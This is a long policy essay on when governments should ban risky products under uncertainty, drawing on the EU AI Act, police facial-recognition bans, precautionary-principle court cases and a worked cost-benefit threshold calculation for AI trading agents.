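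In 2021, the European Commission considered banning exploitative profiling of voters and consumers, but decided that the proposed Digital Services Act and existing laws on data and consumer protection dealt with it. It also rejected a ban on predictive policing, relying instead on requirements for high-risk systems that nobody had tried. Those requirements were still untried in 2026, when the Commission again treated them as a reason not to add a ban.

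The Commission compared the options more carefully for live face recognition in public places. It considered a total ban, a partial ban with strict conditions for the remaining uses, and the ordinary high-risk requirements alone. It rejected a total ban because the police could not then use the technology against an imminent terrorist threat, and the ordinary requirements because they would not prevent arbitrary use. These reasons are predictions about how the police would behave, but the Commission did at least compare a ban with the alternatives.

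Another weakness is that the incidents come from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the database draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models then classify events by whether they involve harm or possible harm from AI. The OECD does not independently verify the articles, and it acknowledges that they probably cover only some incidents.

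News outlets will report a fake nude of a celebrity, but probably not the case of an asylum seeker whose application suffers because software misread her face, and she may never find out what happened. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* shows that reporters also lose interest in some subjects and take up others, so reports can fall even if harm does not. The database may also count a long-running scandal more than once, because it is likely to treat articles published more than four days after an event as a separate event.

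The Commission acknowledged that the databases were incomplete and unverified. That is a good reason not to read much into the total of 3,791, and also not to treat an absence of incidents as evidence of safety. The Commission came close to treating it that way when it noted that it had found no incidents involving AI systems for independent learning.

The method is also poorly suited to harms that have not happened yet. The OECD's database includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. But the Commission excluded hypothetical incidents and studied only those in which damage had occurred or had been reasonably likely. An unreleased product will have no incidents, however dangerous it looks. The FDA, by contrast, can ban a medical device before it has injured anyone.

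The evidence was old even for products already in use. The Commission's incident data ended nearly seven months before the Grok episode began, so in its review the Commission could not consider the largest known case of the only practice where it found a gap.

### Reasons to wait for better evidence

Still, the Commission has good reason to be cautious. It can add uses to the high-risk list on its own, but only the EU's legislators can add or remove a prohibition. A mistaken ban may therefore last for years, so it makes sense to first try the rule that is easier to correct.

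If requests alone were enough to justify a ban, the list of prohibitions would depend on who organised the best campaign. One suggestion was to ban voice clones in consumer apps. This would affect scammers, but also people who use a cloned voice because they lost their own to illness. The Commission thought the existing bans might already cover fraudsters' use of AI if it caused significant financial harm.

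A ban can also prevent a government from learning whether a milder rule would have worked. If the EU had banned emotion recognition at its borders in 2026, authorities would never have found out how well the high-risk rules protect migrants.

These arguments are most convincing when the milder rule is already in force and somebody is measuring its results. They are much weaker for emotion recognition in migration, because people will bear the risk until the rule takes effect, and then until there is evidence of whether it works. The Commission promised to monitor the areas it had flagged, but did not say what evidence would change its mind. Its next assessment is due in 2026.

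### Police bans on facial recognition

The review has little evidence on whether people would obey a new ban, but American cities have more experience of this. By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to prohibit police from using facial recognition, according to MacMillan's (2024) investigation for *The Washington Post*. The software compares a suspect's photograph with a database that may contain millions of faces. By the same month, seven innocent Americans, six of them Black, had sued over wrongful arrests involving the technology.

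San Francisco passed the first ban on police use of facial recognition in 2019. According to Ellis's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*, the city's supervisors declared that the danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits". That judgement compares the technology's harms with its benefits, but it does not compare a ban with a milder rule, such as requiring a warrant. The ban changed little for the police at first because they were not using facial recognition, according to MIT Technology Review.

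Many of the bans had gaps. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 of them and found six cities where officials said police could still get results from other agencies or private companies. Pittsburgh's ban did not apply to technology run by another government body. A council member who voted for it under protest told colleagues that it "does not stop facial recognition".

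Better drafting can close that gap. San Francisco barred city departments from using even information obtained from facial recognition, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019) explains. Portland, Oregon, went further by also banning private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public, such as restaurants.

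But officers broke even well-drafted bans. MacMillan found that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for at least five searches, none of which produced a match. The department admitted that the requests violated the ban, but it faced no consequences from the city. In Austin, Texas, where the ban also covered information obtained from the technology, officers received the results of at least 13 searches from police in a nearby suburb, and had explicitly asked for at least six of those searches.

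Thirteen known searches in 20 months is a small number for one of the country's largest cities. If Austin's police would otherwise have run hundreds, the ban prevented most of them. But the true number may be higher, because police rarely mention facial recognition in their reports and prosecutors usually don't have to tell defendants about it. A fair test would compare all searches by similar departments with and without a ban, but many departments don't keep the necessary records.

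Some of the Austin searches appear to have identified suspects, including a man later charged with aggravated assault. It is unclear whether the police could have found them by other means, but a city comparing a ban with a milder rule should count such cases as a possible loss from the ban.

### What happened in New Orleans

New Orleans has tried both a ban and a milder rule. The city council banned facial recognition in 2020, a month after The Lens revealed that the police had been using it despite years of denials (*New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*). In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4–2 to let officers request searches when investigating violent crimes (Police Magazine, 2022).

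The reversal shows that the ban had lost political support. To show that the ban had caused the crime, the council would have needed evidence of cases that the police could not solve without facial recognition. A government deciding whether to adopt a ban should still consider how long it will last, because a ban that is reversed within two years may protect people less than a milder rule that lasts. San Francisco voters also loosened their city's ban in March 2024 by approving a measure that lets police use drones with facial recognition, as SFist (2024) reported.

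The milder rule in New Orleans did not work either. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) reports that Project NOLA, a private non-profit, ran more than 200 facial recognition cameras in the city and sent officers live alerts when the cameras recognised someone on a list. The Louisiana branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told Michigan Public (2025) that the 2022 rule did not allow an outside organisation to use live facial recognition. *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (Axios, 2025) reports that the system had been active since 2022 and that the police chief paused the alerts in April 2025 amid questions about their legality. The chief then asked the council to loosen the rule. According to the ACLU, the council considered a law endorsing the system but did not pass one.

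Police in New Orleans got around the city's milder rule on a much larger scale than the known breaches of the bans in San Francisco and Austin, so evasion, which opponents often cite as an argument against bans, is a problem for milder rules too. One city can't show which approach works better in general, but a ban is often easier to check. An inspector who finds any facial recognition search has found a breach of a complete ban, whereas under the New Orleans rule the inspector would also have to establish what crime the police were investigating and who had run the search.

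## Banning provisionally, before there is proof

Governments sometimes have to decide whether to allow a product before anyone can produce good evidence about it. One option is a provisional ban, which gives researchers time to find out more before the government decides again. California's four-year ban on chatbot toys and New York's five-year ban are both temporary, but they will serve that purpose only if someone uses the time to study how the toys affect children.

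A government needs less evidence for a provisional ban than for a permanent one, because it has promised to review the ban and correct any mistakes. But a government with a weak case may call its ban temporary and then keep it for decades.

### What the precautionary principle requires

The usual legal argument for acting early is the precautionary principle. Governments agreed on the best-known version in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under it, governments that face a threat of grave or permanent harm to the environment may not put off cost-effective measures merely because scientists are not yet sure of the danger. It doesn't require governments to ban everything whose safety is uncertain.

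The EU treaties apply the precautionary principle to the environment without defining it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) extended it to human, animal and plant health and explained how the Commission would use it. The communication is not binding, but European judges later adopted much of its reasoning.

Under the guidelines, scientists first identify the possible harm and assess the available data as fully as they can. They consider how severe the harm would be and whether it would be reversible, and they state what they don't know. Politicians then decide whether society should accept the risk. They may decide to do nothing, or only to fund research.

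If politicians act, they must weigh the costs and benefits of acting against those of not acting. They must treat similar products alike and review the measure as the science develops. They should also consider milder measures that would protect people equally well, and must not aim for zero risk. The European Commission accepted that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.

Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives need approval before they can sell these products, so they bear the burden of proof. For most other products, the burden falls on consumers or public authorities. EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, explains that the EU can shift the burden to the maker of a particular product but not to all makers in general.

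A provisional ban makes more sense when research could settle the question behind it. For example, a government can sensibly act while researchers find out whether a chatbot makes children lonelier. But a lack of data is no argument for banning social scoring as an offense to human dignity, because no study will settle whether it is one.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

Farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. *Council Regulation (EC) No 2821/98* (Council of the European Union, 1998) banned four of these antibiotics. National ministers feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, and that related medicines would then stop working.

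The ministers had much better evidence of resistant bacteria in food from animals than of harm to patients. For virginiamycin, one of the four antibiotics, researchers had found resistant bacteria in 22% of food from pigs and 54% of food from poultry. The evidence that resistance could reach people came from a Dutch farmer, who carried a resistant strain with the same genetic fingerprint as one from his poultry, and from a Danish experiment in which resistance passed between bacteria inside rats. The ministers knew of no patient in Denmark whose treatment had failed because of virginiamycin, since doctors there did not yet use the related medicines.

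The ministers banned virginiamycin even though the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that it posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The committee thought a full risk assessment would have to wait for figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people.

Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued over the ban, as did Alpharma, which made bacitracin zinc, another of the four antibiotics. The EU's Court of First Instance, now the General Court, upheld the ban in 2002. According to the court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), nobody had proved a link between the additives and antibiotic resistance in humans. The judges allowed bans without such proof, but not bans based on "mere conjecture", and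 said there must be some probability of harm.

*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) quotes the judges' warning against a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk". But the judges thought that waiting for the harm to happen would defeat the purpose of precaution. They gave weight to the fact that antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible, so a government that waited for treatments to fail could not undo the damage by banning the antibiotic afterwards.

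The judges let the ministers go against the committee's advice because scientists have no democratic mandate to decide how much risk is acceptable. But ministers who do this must give reasons of at least the same scientific quality as the advice, so citing public concern alone would not be enough.

In Alpharma's case, the committee had given no opinion on bacitracin zinc, but the judges let the ministers rely on what scientists knew about similar antibiotics and exclude drugs also used in human medicine from feed. The ministers had left four other feed antibiotics on sale, mostly because they saw no sign that these would weaken human medicines. They therefore defined the banned category by how the harm would occur.

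The evidence about companion chatbots is probably more than conjecture by the standard in *Pfizer*. In the British trial, chatbots' relationship-seeking behaviour increased adults' attachment, and testers posing as teenagers have repeatedly received dangerous replies. A European government would still need scientists to assess whether these findings apply to the children and products it wants a ban to cover. The evidence about toys for three-year-olds is weaker because it consists mainly of tests of what the toys can say.

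### Pesticides and bees

In March 2012, two studies in *Science* suggested that ordinary levels of neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides, could considerably affect honeybee and bumblebee colonies. The European Food Safety Authority first said more research was needed. In January 2013, after a fuller assessment, it identified high acute risks to bees from contaminated dust, nectar and pollen, along with many gaps in the data.

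That May, the European Commission restricted three neonicotinoids. It banned most uses on about 100 crops, including maize and oilseed rape, but allowed use in greenhouses. Bayer, which made two of the three, challenged the decision and lost at the European Court of Justice in 2021 (*Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission*).

The judges ruled that the European Commission needed only "solid and convincing evidence" that raised reasonable doubt about whether the insecticides still met the conditions for approval. The maker then had to show that they did. The Commission did not have to wait for studies already under way or give Bayer time to run new ones to fill gaps in the evidence. It also needed no more proof against an insecticide already on sale than against a new one.

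A Bayer spokesperson told the Insurance Journal (2021) that the ruling gave the European Commission "almost carte blanche" to reopen approvals on the slightest evidence. The standard is low, since reasonable doubt about safety is much easier to establish than harm. But EU law already required pesticide makers to show that their products were acceptable, and the judges only decided when makers must do so again. Most chatbot makers need no such approval, so a European authority could not use *Bayer* to make them prove their products safe. *Bayer* would be a better precedent if legislators introduced a licence for companion chatbots.

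The European Commission lost a related case over another insecticide, fipronil. *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (General Court of the European Union, 2018) reports that the court annulled most of the restrictions on fipronil because the Commission had not compared their consequences with those of doing nothing. This omission itself breached the precautionary principle.

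The fipronil ruling concerned a Commission decision, so judges would not necessarily annul the nudification ban, which legislators adopted without an impact assessment. But the ruling makes it harder to treat precaution as a substitute for comparing options.

Later evidence supported the bee restrictions. In February 2018 the food safety authority concluded that most uses of the three neonicotinoids posed a risk to bees, and the EU banned all outdoor use that year. Several governments still kept granting emergency exemptions. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that they could not exempt treated seeds that the EU had expressly prohibited.

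### Hormone-treated beef

Europe had less success defending its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules let each country choose how much risk to accept but require food safety measures to be based on a risk assessment. If the evidence is insufficient, a country may act provisionally, provided it seeks the missing information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

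Europe defended its ban as a permanent measure instead of relying on that exception, and it lost before the WTO's Appellate Body in January 1998. The studies it cited did not focus on hormone residues in meat from treated cattle. Evidence that a hormone can cause cancer is not enough to show that traces of it in meat do. Citing a teenager's death as evidence about chatbot toys has the same weakness.

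According to the European Commission, the Appellate Body accepted in its ruling that governments may rely on a minority view held by "qualified and respected scientists". Europe still lost because its research did not address the right question.

Europe kept the ban, and from 1999 the United States imposed tariffs on European goods in response. In 2003 the EU passed a law that permanently banned one hormone, oestradiol, for growth promotion and provisionally banned five others. The European Union (2003) acknowledged that nobody could yet quantify the risk from those five. The law required the European Commission to seek more information and review the ban regularly, but set no end date.

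A second WTO ruling, in 2008, was more favourable to Europe, but the Appellate Body did not decide whether the provisional ban was lawful. The ruling recorded Europe's view that judges should not ignore genuine scientific uncertainty, especially when new evidence casts doubt on earlier assessments (WTO, 2008). The two sides later settled the dispute with a larger quota for American producers of hormone-free beef, which reduced the pressure to resolve the scientific question.

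The Food Safety Authority of Ireland's *Hormones in Meat* still lists the prohibition on growth hormones. The EU declared its ban on the five hormones provisional 23 years ago and has kept it since.

### Predicting what China might do with TikTok

In January 2025, the US Supreme Court accepted a prediction of harm in a case about the video app TikTok. Congress had made it illegal to distribute or maintain the app in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control. Lawmakers feared that China would force ByteDance to hand over data on 170 million American users, which China could use for blackmail or espionage.

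In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to use the app to obtain Americans' data, because it had better ways to collect intelligence. The justices wrote that courts owe "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress", even if China had not yet used TikTok this way. They relied on evidence that China had spent years collecting such data by other means and that its laws could compel companies to help.

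The TikTok ruling looks very different from the video game case, in which the court refused to accept California's prediction that violent games would harm children. The main reason is that California restricted games because of their content, while the justices treated the TikTok law as a restriction on foreign control of data, regardless of what users said in their videos. They therefore applied the lower standard that the court later used for Texas's age checks on pornography sites.

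As an alternative to a ban, US officials had also negotiated with ByteDance over a security agreement through 2021 and 2022, but they decided that the company's proposal did not reduce the risk enough. The law banned TikTok only if its ownership did not change.

The justices stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their decision and wrote that a law aimed at any other company would need a separate inquiry. They also emphasised that courts give the government more latitude on national security, where information is hard to get. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but had serious doubts that the law was neutral about content, and he noted that the court had only a fortnight to resolve the case.

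*TikTok* would probably help a state defend a ban on toys that send children's conversations to a hostile government. It gives little support to New York's rule against a chatbot telling a child that it has feelings, because that rule depends on what the chatbot says.

However, the passage about deferring to predictions comes from an earlier case about cable television, so courts can also apply it outside national security. It might help defend a law that limited how long companies keep children's conversations, but judges would still expect evidence for the prediction.

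TikTok became unavailable to American users soon after the ruling but quickly returned, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). President Trump ordered officials not to enforce the law and extended that order several times while he sought a deal. The delays make it harder to argue that the government could not have waited for better evidence, though they don't show that the danger was imaginary.

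### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that a laboratory might create a dangerous microbe that could spread. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments voluntarily.

The pause covered two specific kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours, into bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The letter also called for research on the risks, official guidelines and an international meeting.

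That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California. The roughly 150 participants, most of them scientists, recommended replacing the pause with safety rules graded by risk. Low-risk experiments would need only ordinary laboratory precautions. Riskier ones would need sealed facilities or weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous would remain off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued similar guidelines in 1976.

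Researchers then tested some of the fears. In one set of experiments, they gave mice bacteria carrying DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Other research showed that the weakened laboratory strains did not easily establish themselves in the human gut. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments needed no special approval.

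Some scientists, including James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think they had overreacted. But in 1974 nobody had done the experiments that later reassured them, and the pause lasted only seven months. A more reasonable complaint is that the stricter rules after 1976 slowed useful research for longer than necessary.

The pause would be hard to copy for a product already on sale. It relied on a fairly small group of scientists who knew one another and shared funders. A toymaker that voluntarily stopped selling chatbot toys would lose customers to its competitors. A legal ban would prevent this by applying to every toymaker, but it would also give companies a reason to fight the ban instead of doing the research.

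### The ban on blinding lasers

Governments acted even earlier against laser weapons designed to blind soldiers. The eye focuses a laser beam onto the retina, where it can burn the tissue so badly that no treatment restores sight. In the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could do this at long range, and by 1995 a Chinese company was advertising one at arms fairs.

In October 1995, states agreed on a protocol that prohibits using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It took effect in 1998. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs, even if these occasionally blind someone. As with the EU's rule on purpose-built nudification apps, whether a product falls under the outright ban depends on what its designer intended.

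Unlike Berg's pause, the ban on blinding laser weapons is permanent and does not require further research. Doctors already knew what a laser does to an eye, so experiments on soldiers would have added nothing useful. States were uncertain only about how many armies would buy the weapons. Prototypes, military budgets and advertisements were reasonable evidence of demand, and legislators could use similar evidence for an AI product that companies have announced but not yet sold.

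No army has used blinding lasers widely since then. The treaty may be part of the reason, but it has no inspection system, and armies may have found other weapons more useful. The treaty is better evidence that states can agree on a ban before there are many victims than that such a ban works.

### What to write into a provisional ban

These cases suggest that a sound provisional ban should state the harm it is meant to prevent, require research, end on a fixed date, set conditions for ending earlier, and say who must supply the evidence. None of the measures below did all of this.

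| Measure | Feared harm | Who was to gather evidence | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on some DNA experiments, 1974 | New microbes spread disease or drug resistance | Scientists and the NIH | When scientists understood the hazards better or could contain them |
| Ban on four feed antibiotics, 1998 | Medicines stop working in people | Mainly the makers | No end date, but a review due by the end of 2000 |
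| Provisional ban on five hormones, 2003 | Residues in beef harm people who eat it | The European Commission | No end date, but regular review |
| TikTok law, 2024 | China obtains Americans' data | Nobody in particular | When TikTok is no longer under Chinese control |

The stated harm should be specific enough for research to show that it isn't happening. "AI toys damage childhood" is too vague, because supporters of a ban could always find another kind of damage. A testable hypothesis would be that children aged three to five who play with a chatbot toy for a year talk less with other children than those who play with an ordinary doll do. Legislators might need several such hypotheses to cover the harms they fear. If studies disproved them all, legislators would have to lift the ban or openly give a different reason for it.

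Researchers can't follow ordinary families using a toy that shops may not sell, so the ban should allow supervised trials, with parents' consent and a rule for stopping if children seem distressed. Researchers could also compare New York with states where the toys remain legal, much as they compared magnet injuries before and after the rule on magnet sets. If the makers pay for this research, someone else should design and publish it, because the makers would profit from a reassuring result.

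### How long the ban should last

A fixed end date forces legislators to decide again, but it also favors whichever side benefits from a lack of evidence. Companies can wait out a ban that ends automatically without producing any evidence, while officials who support a ban that continues automatically have little reason to look for evidence against it. The European Commission's 2000 guidelines tie review mainly to scientific progress, which avoids ending protection on an arbitrary date. That approach works poorly when the science moves slowly or nobody is in a hurry to finish it, as the hormone ban shows.

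An earlier antibiotic ban shows how a review can fail even when it has a deadline. In January 1997 the EU banned avoparcin in feed as an interim measure and promised to review the ban by the end of 1998, using research that the makers in particular were supposed to do. In December 1998 the ministers saw "no reason for the prohibition to be reviewed" because the Commission had received no new information. That might be fair if the makers had failed to do their research, but a government could use the same reasoning to keep any ban indefinitely.

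After Denmark banned avoparcin in 1995, its monitoring found that the proportion of one common gut bacterium in chickens resistant to this class of drugs fell from 73% that year to about 6% in 2000. This supported the claim that avoparcin in feed had been causing resistance in animals, although it did not show how many patients had benefited. The EU ended the use of all antibiotics as growth promoters in 2006.

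A reasonable compromise would be a ban that expires unless legislators renew it, with renewal allowed only after they publish what they have learned. If the studies are unfinished, legislators could extend the ban for a year and explain the delay. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did something similar in 1976. It asked Harvard and MIT to suspend riskier DNA experiments for three months while a board of residents examined them. The council extended the suspension once, then allowed the experiments in early 1977 under extra safety rules. By contrast, the AI Act's prohibitions have a yearly review but no expiry date.

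### Who has to show what before the ban ends

It must be possible to meet the conditions for lifting a provisional ban. No company can prove that its toy will never harm a child. If 3,000 children used a toy for a year and none suffered a particular serious injury, researchers could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. Showing that it was below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 children, which would be impossible in a supervised trial. Legislators who want that much certainty are in effect choosing a permanent ban.

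They could instead require a toy to pass a set of safety tests and do no worse than an ordinary talking doll in a study of a few thousand children. They should set these conditions before the results arrive. Otherwise, supporters of the ban can answer any reassuring study by demanding a larger one, and companies can dismiss any worrying result as applying only to last year's model.

The TikTok law had an unusually clear condition for ending the ban, which was that the company change its ownership. That condition made sense only because the alleged danger came from who controlled the app. A change of ownership wouldn't remove a toy's suspected effect on children's speech.

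Putting the burden of proof on makers is reasonable when they have the data and profit from the product. This is harder to do for a whole category, because one company may pay for a study that benefits all its competitors. Pfizer did not have this problem because it was the only producer of virginiamycin, but dozens of small companies might sell chatbot toys. Legislators could charge every company that wants to enter the market a fee for shared research and require each one to show that its toy resembles those in the study.

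Even a fair rule can favour large companies, because they can survive several years without sales, while a small developer may run out of money before the first results arrive. A public body should therefore pay for some of the research, particularly if the product might help people with few alternatives, such as children who struggle to speak.

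## Calculating how likely a severe harm must be to justify a ban

A legislature that lets a toy back on sale once researchers have shown that it injures fewer than one child in 1,000 has decided that this rate is safe enough. The rate might be reasonable for grazed knees, but it is far too high for deaths. To set it sensibly, legislators need to know the threshold probability, above which a ban does more good on average than the best alternative. They can calculate this from the size of the harm, the share of it that the ban would prevent and the ban's drawbacks.

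### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a product is dangerous, and H the loss it causes if it is. A ban rarely prevents the whole loss, because some people get hold of the product anyway. Let e be the share of the loss that the ban prevents, and C the value of everything people give up because of the ban, including the product's benefits.

If the product is dangerous, the ban saves e × H. That happens with probability p, so the average saving is p × e × H. The ban beats doing nothing when this saving is larger than C, or in other words when

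p > C ÷ (e × H)

A milder rule has its own cost and averts its own share of the loss. The ban beats it only if the ban's extra saving exceeds its extra cost:

p > (ban's cost − milder rule's cost) ÷ (H × (ban's share − milder rule's share))

The judges in the asbestos case wanted the EPA to make this second comparison.

### An example with electricity traders

Suppose companies start using AI agents to trade electricity, and engineers worry that the agents might destabilise the grid. If the agents are dangerous, blackouts over the next five years will cost €500 billion. A ban would cost €2 billion and avert only half of those losses, because traders in neighbouring countries would keep using the agents. A milder rule that capped the size of each trade would cost €0.3 billion and avert 40% of the losses.

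The ban would cost €2 billion and save €250 billion if the danger is real, so it is better than doing nothing if the probability of the danger is above 2 ÷ 250, or 0.8%. Compared with the cap, the ban would cost €1.7 billion more and save €50 billion more if the danger is real, so the probability must be above 1.7 ÷ 50, or 3.4%.

If engineers put the probability of danger at 1%, the ban saves €2.5 billion on average and costs €2 billion, a gain of €0.5 billion. The cap saves €2 billion on average and costs €0.3 billion, a gain of €1.7 billion. A minister who compared the ban only with doing nothing would adopt it and miss out on the additional €1.2 billion from the cap.

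The threshold is only as reliable as the figures used to calculate it. If half the traders ignored the cap, so that it averted 20% of the loss instead of 40%, the threshold would fall from 3.4% to 1.1%. Errors in H matter just as much. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of advanced AI, discusses what happens when a regulator greatly overestimates the probability or severity of a catastrophe. In this example, if the blackouts would actually cost €50 billion, the ban would be better than the cap only if their probability were above 34%.

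### What a study is worth

The government could also commission a study. Suppose the study flags 80% of dangerous products and 10% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 products that each have a 1% chance of being dangerous, about 100 would be dangerous. The study would flag 80 of those and 990 of the 9,900 safe products. So 80 of the 1,070 flagged products would be dangerous, or about 7.5%, compared with 20 of the 8,930 unflagged products, or about 0.2%.

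| Study result | Probability of danger | Average gain from the ban, € billion | Average gain from the cap, € billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No study yet | 1% | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Positive | 7.5% | 16.7 | 14.7 |
| Negative | 0.2% | −1.4 | 0.1 |

A positive result justifies the ban even though it is more than 90% likely to be a false alarm, because the blackouts would be so expensive that a 7.5% chance of them is enough. A court that used the balance of probabilities would not accept the result as proof of danger. A negative result doesn't justify repealing the cap, because the cap is better than doing nothing at any probability of blackouts above 0.15%.

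The study is useful only if it could change the decision. It has a 10.7% chance of a positive result, after which the ban would be the better choice by about €2 billion, so the study is worth up to about €218 million. If it gave false alarms 25% of the time, a positive result would raise the probability of severe harm to only 3.1%. The government would then keep the cap whatever the study found, so it should spend the money on something else.

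### The cost of being wrong

The philosopher Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that even in science, the standard of evidence should depend on how bad a mistake would be. No experiment proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Someone who tests whether a drug contains a lethal dose of poison should demand more certainty than someone who checks a batch of belt buckles. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

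In the electricity example, banning the agents instead of capping them wastes €1.7 billion if they are safe. If they are dangerous, capping them instead of banning them loses €48.3 billion, which is the extra €50 billion of damage minus the €1.7 billion saved. Failing to ban dangerous agents is therefore about 28 times as expensive as banning safe ones, so the government should ban them if the odds of danger are better than 1 to 28, which is the same 3.4% probability as before.

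*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) combines these two costs with the odds of danger before the study to calculate how strong new evidence must be. At a 1% chance of danger (odds of 1 to 99), the evidence must be at least 3.5 times as likely to appear if the agents are dangerous as if they are safe. A positive result from the study is eight times as likely, so it is strong enough.

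Scientists also make choices that officials never see. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) describes a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers in 1978, in 1980 for the EPA and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the tumours, so they took majority votes. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the third count.

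If pathologists call every borderline growth harmless, dioxin will look safer than it is and be regulated too little, while calling them all cancerous will lead to too much regulation. Douglas argues that pathologists therefore have to consider which error would be worse. The Consumer Product Safety Commission faced a similar choice over the magnet injuries it could not clearly link to the banned sets.

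A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year cancer study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. The Dow study had 50 rats at each dose, too few to detect one extra case of cancer per 100 rats, so finding no visible effect at the lowest dose did not show that the dose was safe.

Some philosophers, including Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists should only report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 1%, which raises the same problem. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

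The calculation supports having engineers estimate p and leaving the government to weigh the severity of the blackouts, at least as an aim. H already includes that severity. If engineers who dread blackouts report 4% when their evidence supports 1%, the government will count the severity twice and adopt a ban that its own figures don't justify. Engineers can't avoid every judgement about doubtful data, but they can publish the borderline cases separately and show how counting them differently changes p.

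### When waiting is costly

The study is worth €218 million only if its result arrives before any harm does. Suppose instead that the study takes six months, a tenth of the five-year period, and that the costs and any damage build up steadily. A government that did nothing in the meantime would lose €170 million of the cap's benefits on average. The result would apply only to the remaining four and a half years, which reduces its value to €196 million and leaves a net gain from waiting of just €26 million. If the study took a year, the government would lose €340 million by waiting and gain only €174 million from the result.

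But if the government adopts the cap immediately and studies the agents while the cap is in force, it keeps the whole €196 million.

The best-known argument for keeping options open comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose that a dam would earn €10 million, and that the valley it would flood is worth either €18 million or nothing to future visitors, with equal chances. The valley is worth €9 million on average, so a government that had to decide now would build the dam. But if a survey will reveal the valley's value within a year, and waiting reduces the dam's earnings by €1 million, the government should wait. It will then have an equal chance of keeping a valley worth €18 million or building a dam worth €9 million, for an average of €13.5 million.

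Waiting helps because nobody can undo the flooding of a valley, while a government that keeps the valley can still build the dam later. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) explains that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn about the consequences whether or not anyone built. That assumption often fails for AI products, because much of what researchers know about companion chatbots comes from people who already use them. One disadvantage of keeping a product off the market is therefore that nobody learns from its use.

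The argument can support a ban or count against one, depending on which mistake is harder to reverse. A company can withdraw a chatbot from its website, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so a pause before release keeps more options open. Policies can also be irreversible, and the OECD gives the example of spending on equipment that has only one use. A ban can have irreversible effects too, if small companies close and don't reopen when it ends.

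The speed of learning matters as well as the speed of harm. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives a climate example in which waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when they learn slowly and the climate might soon pass a tipping point. Fast adoption of a consumer product likewise favors early action. If the number of users doubles every six months, a two-year study will end with sixteen times as many people exposed as when it began.

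Evidence about AI can also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the choice between an early and a later pause in AI development to do safety research. Pausing later may make the research more productive, because the models are better, and gives the results less time to become obsolete. In one version, half of what researchers have learned stops being useful each time models advance by a set amount. But a later pause gives no protection from hazards that arise before it.

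Tests before release can reduce the need to wait, and regulators can act before the tests are complete. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) suggests tightening safety standards when interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, show a dangerous capability, even if regulators don't yet have a precise probability. Kaivanto favours regulatory sandboxes, which are small supervised trials that usually last about six months. A sandbox limits the damage from a mistake while the regulator learns. The electricity agents, for example, could be tried on a small part of the grid. Kaivanto argues that sandboxes can limit damage in this way for particular uses of a general-purpose model, but not for the model as a whole.

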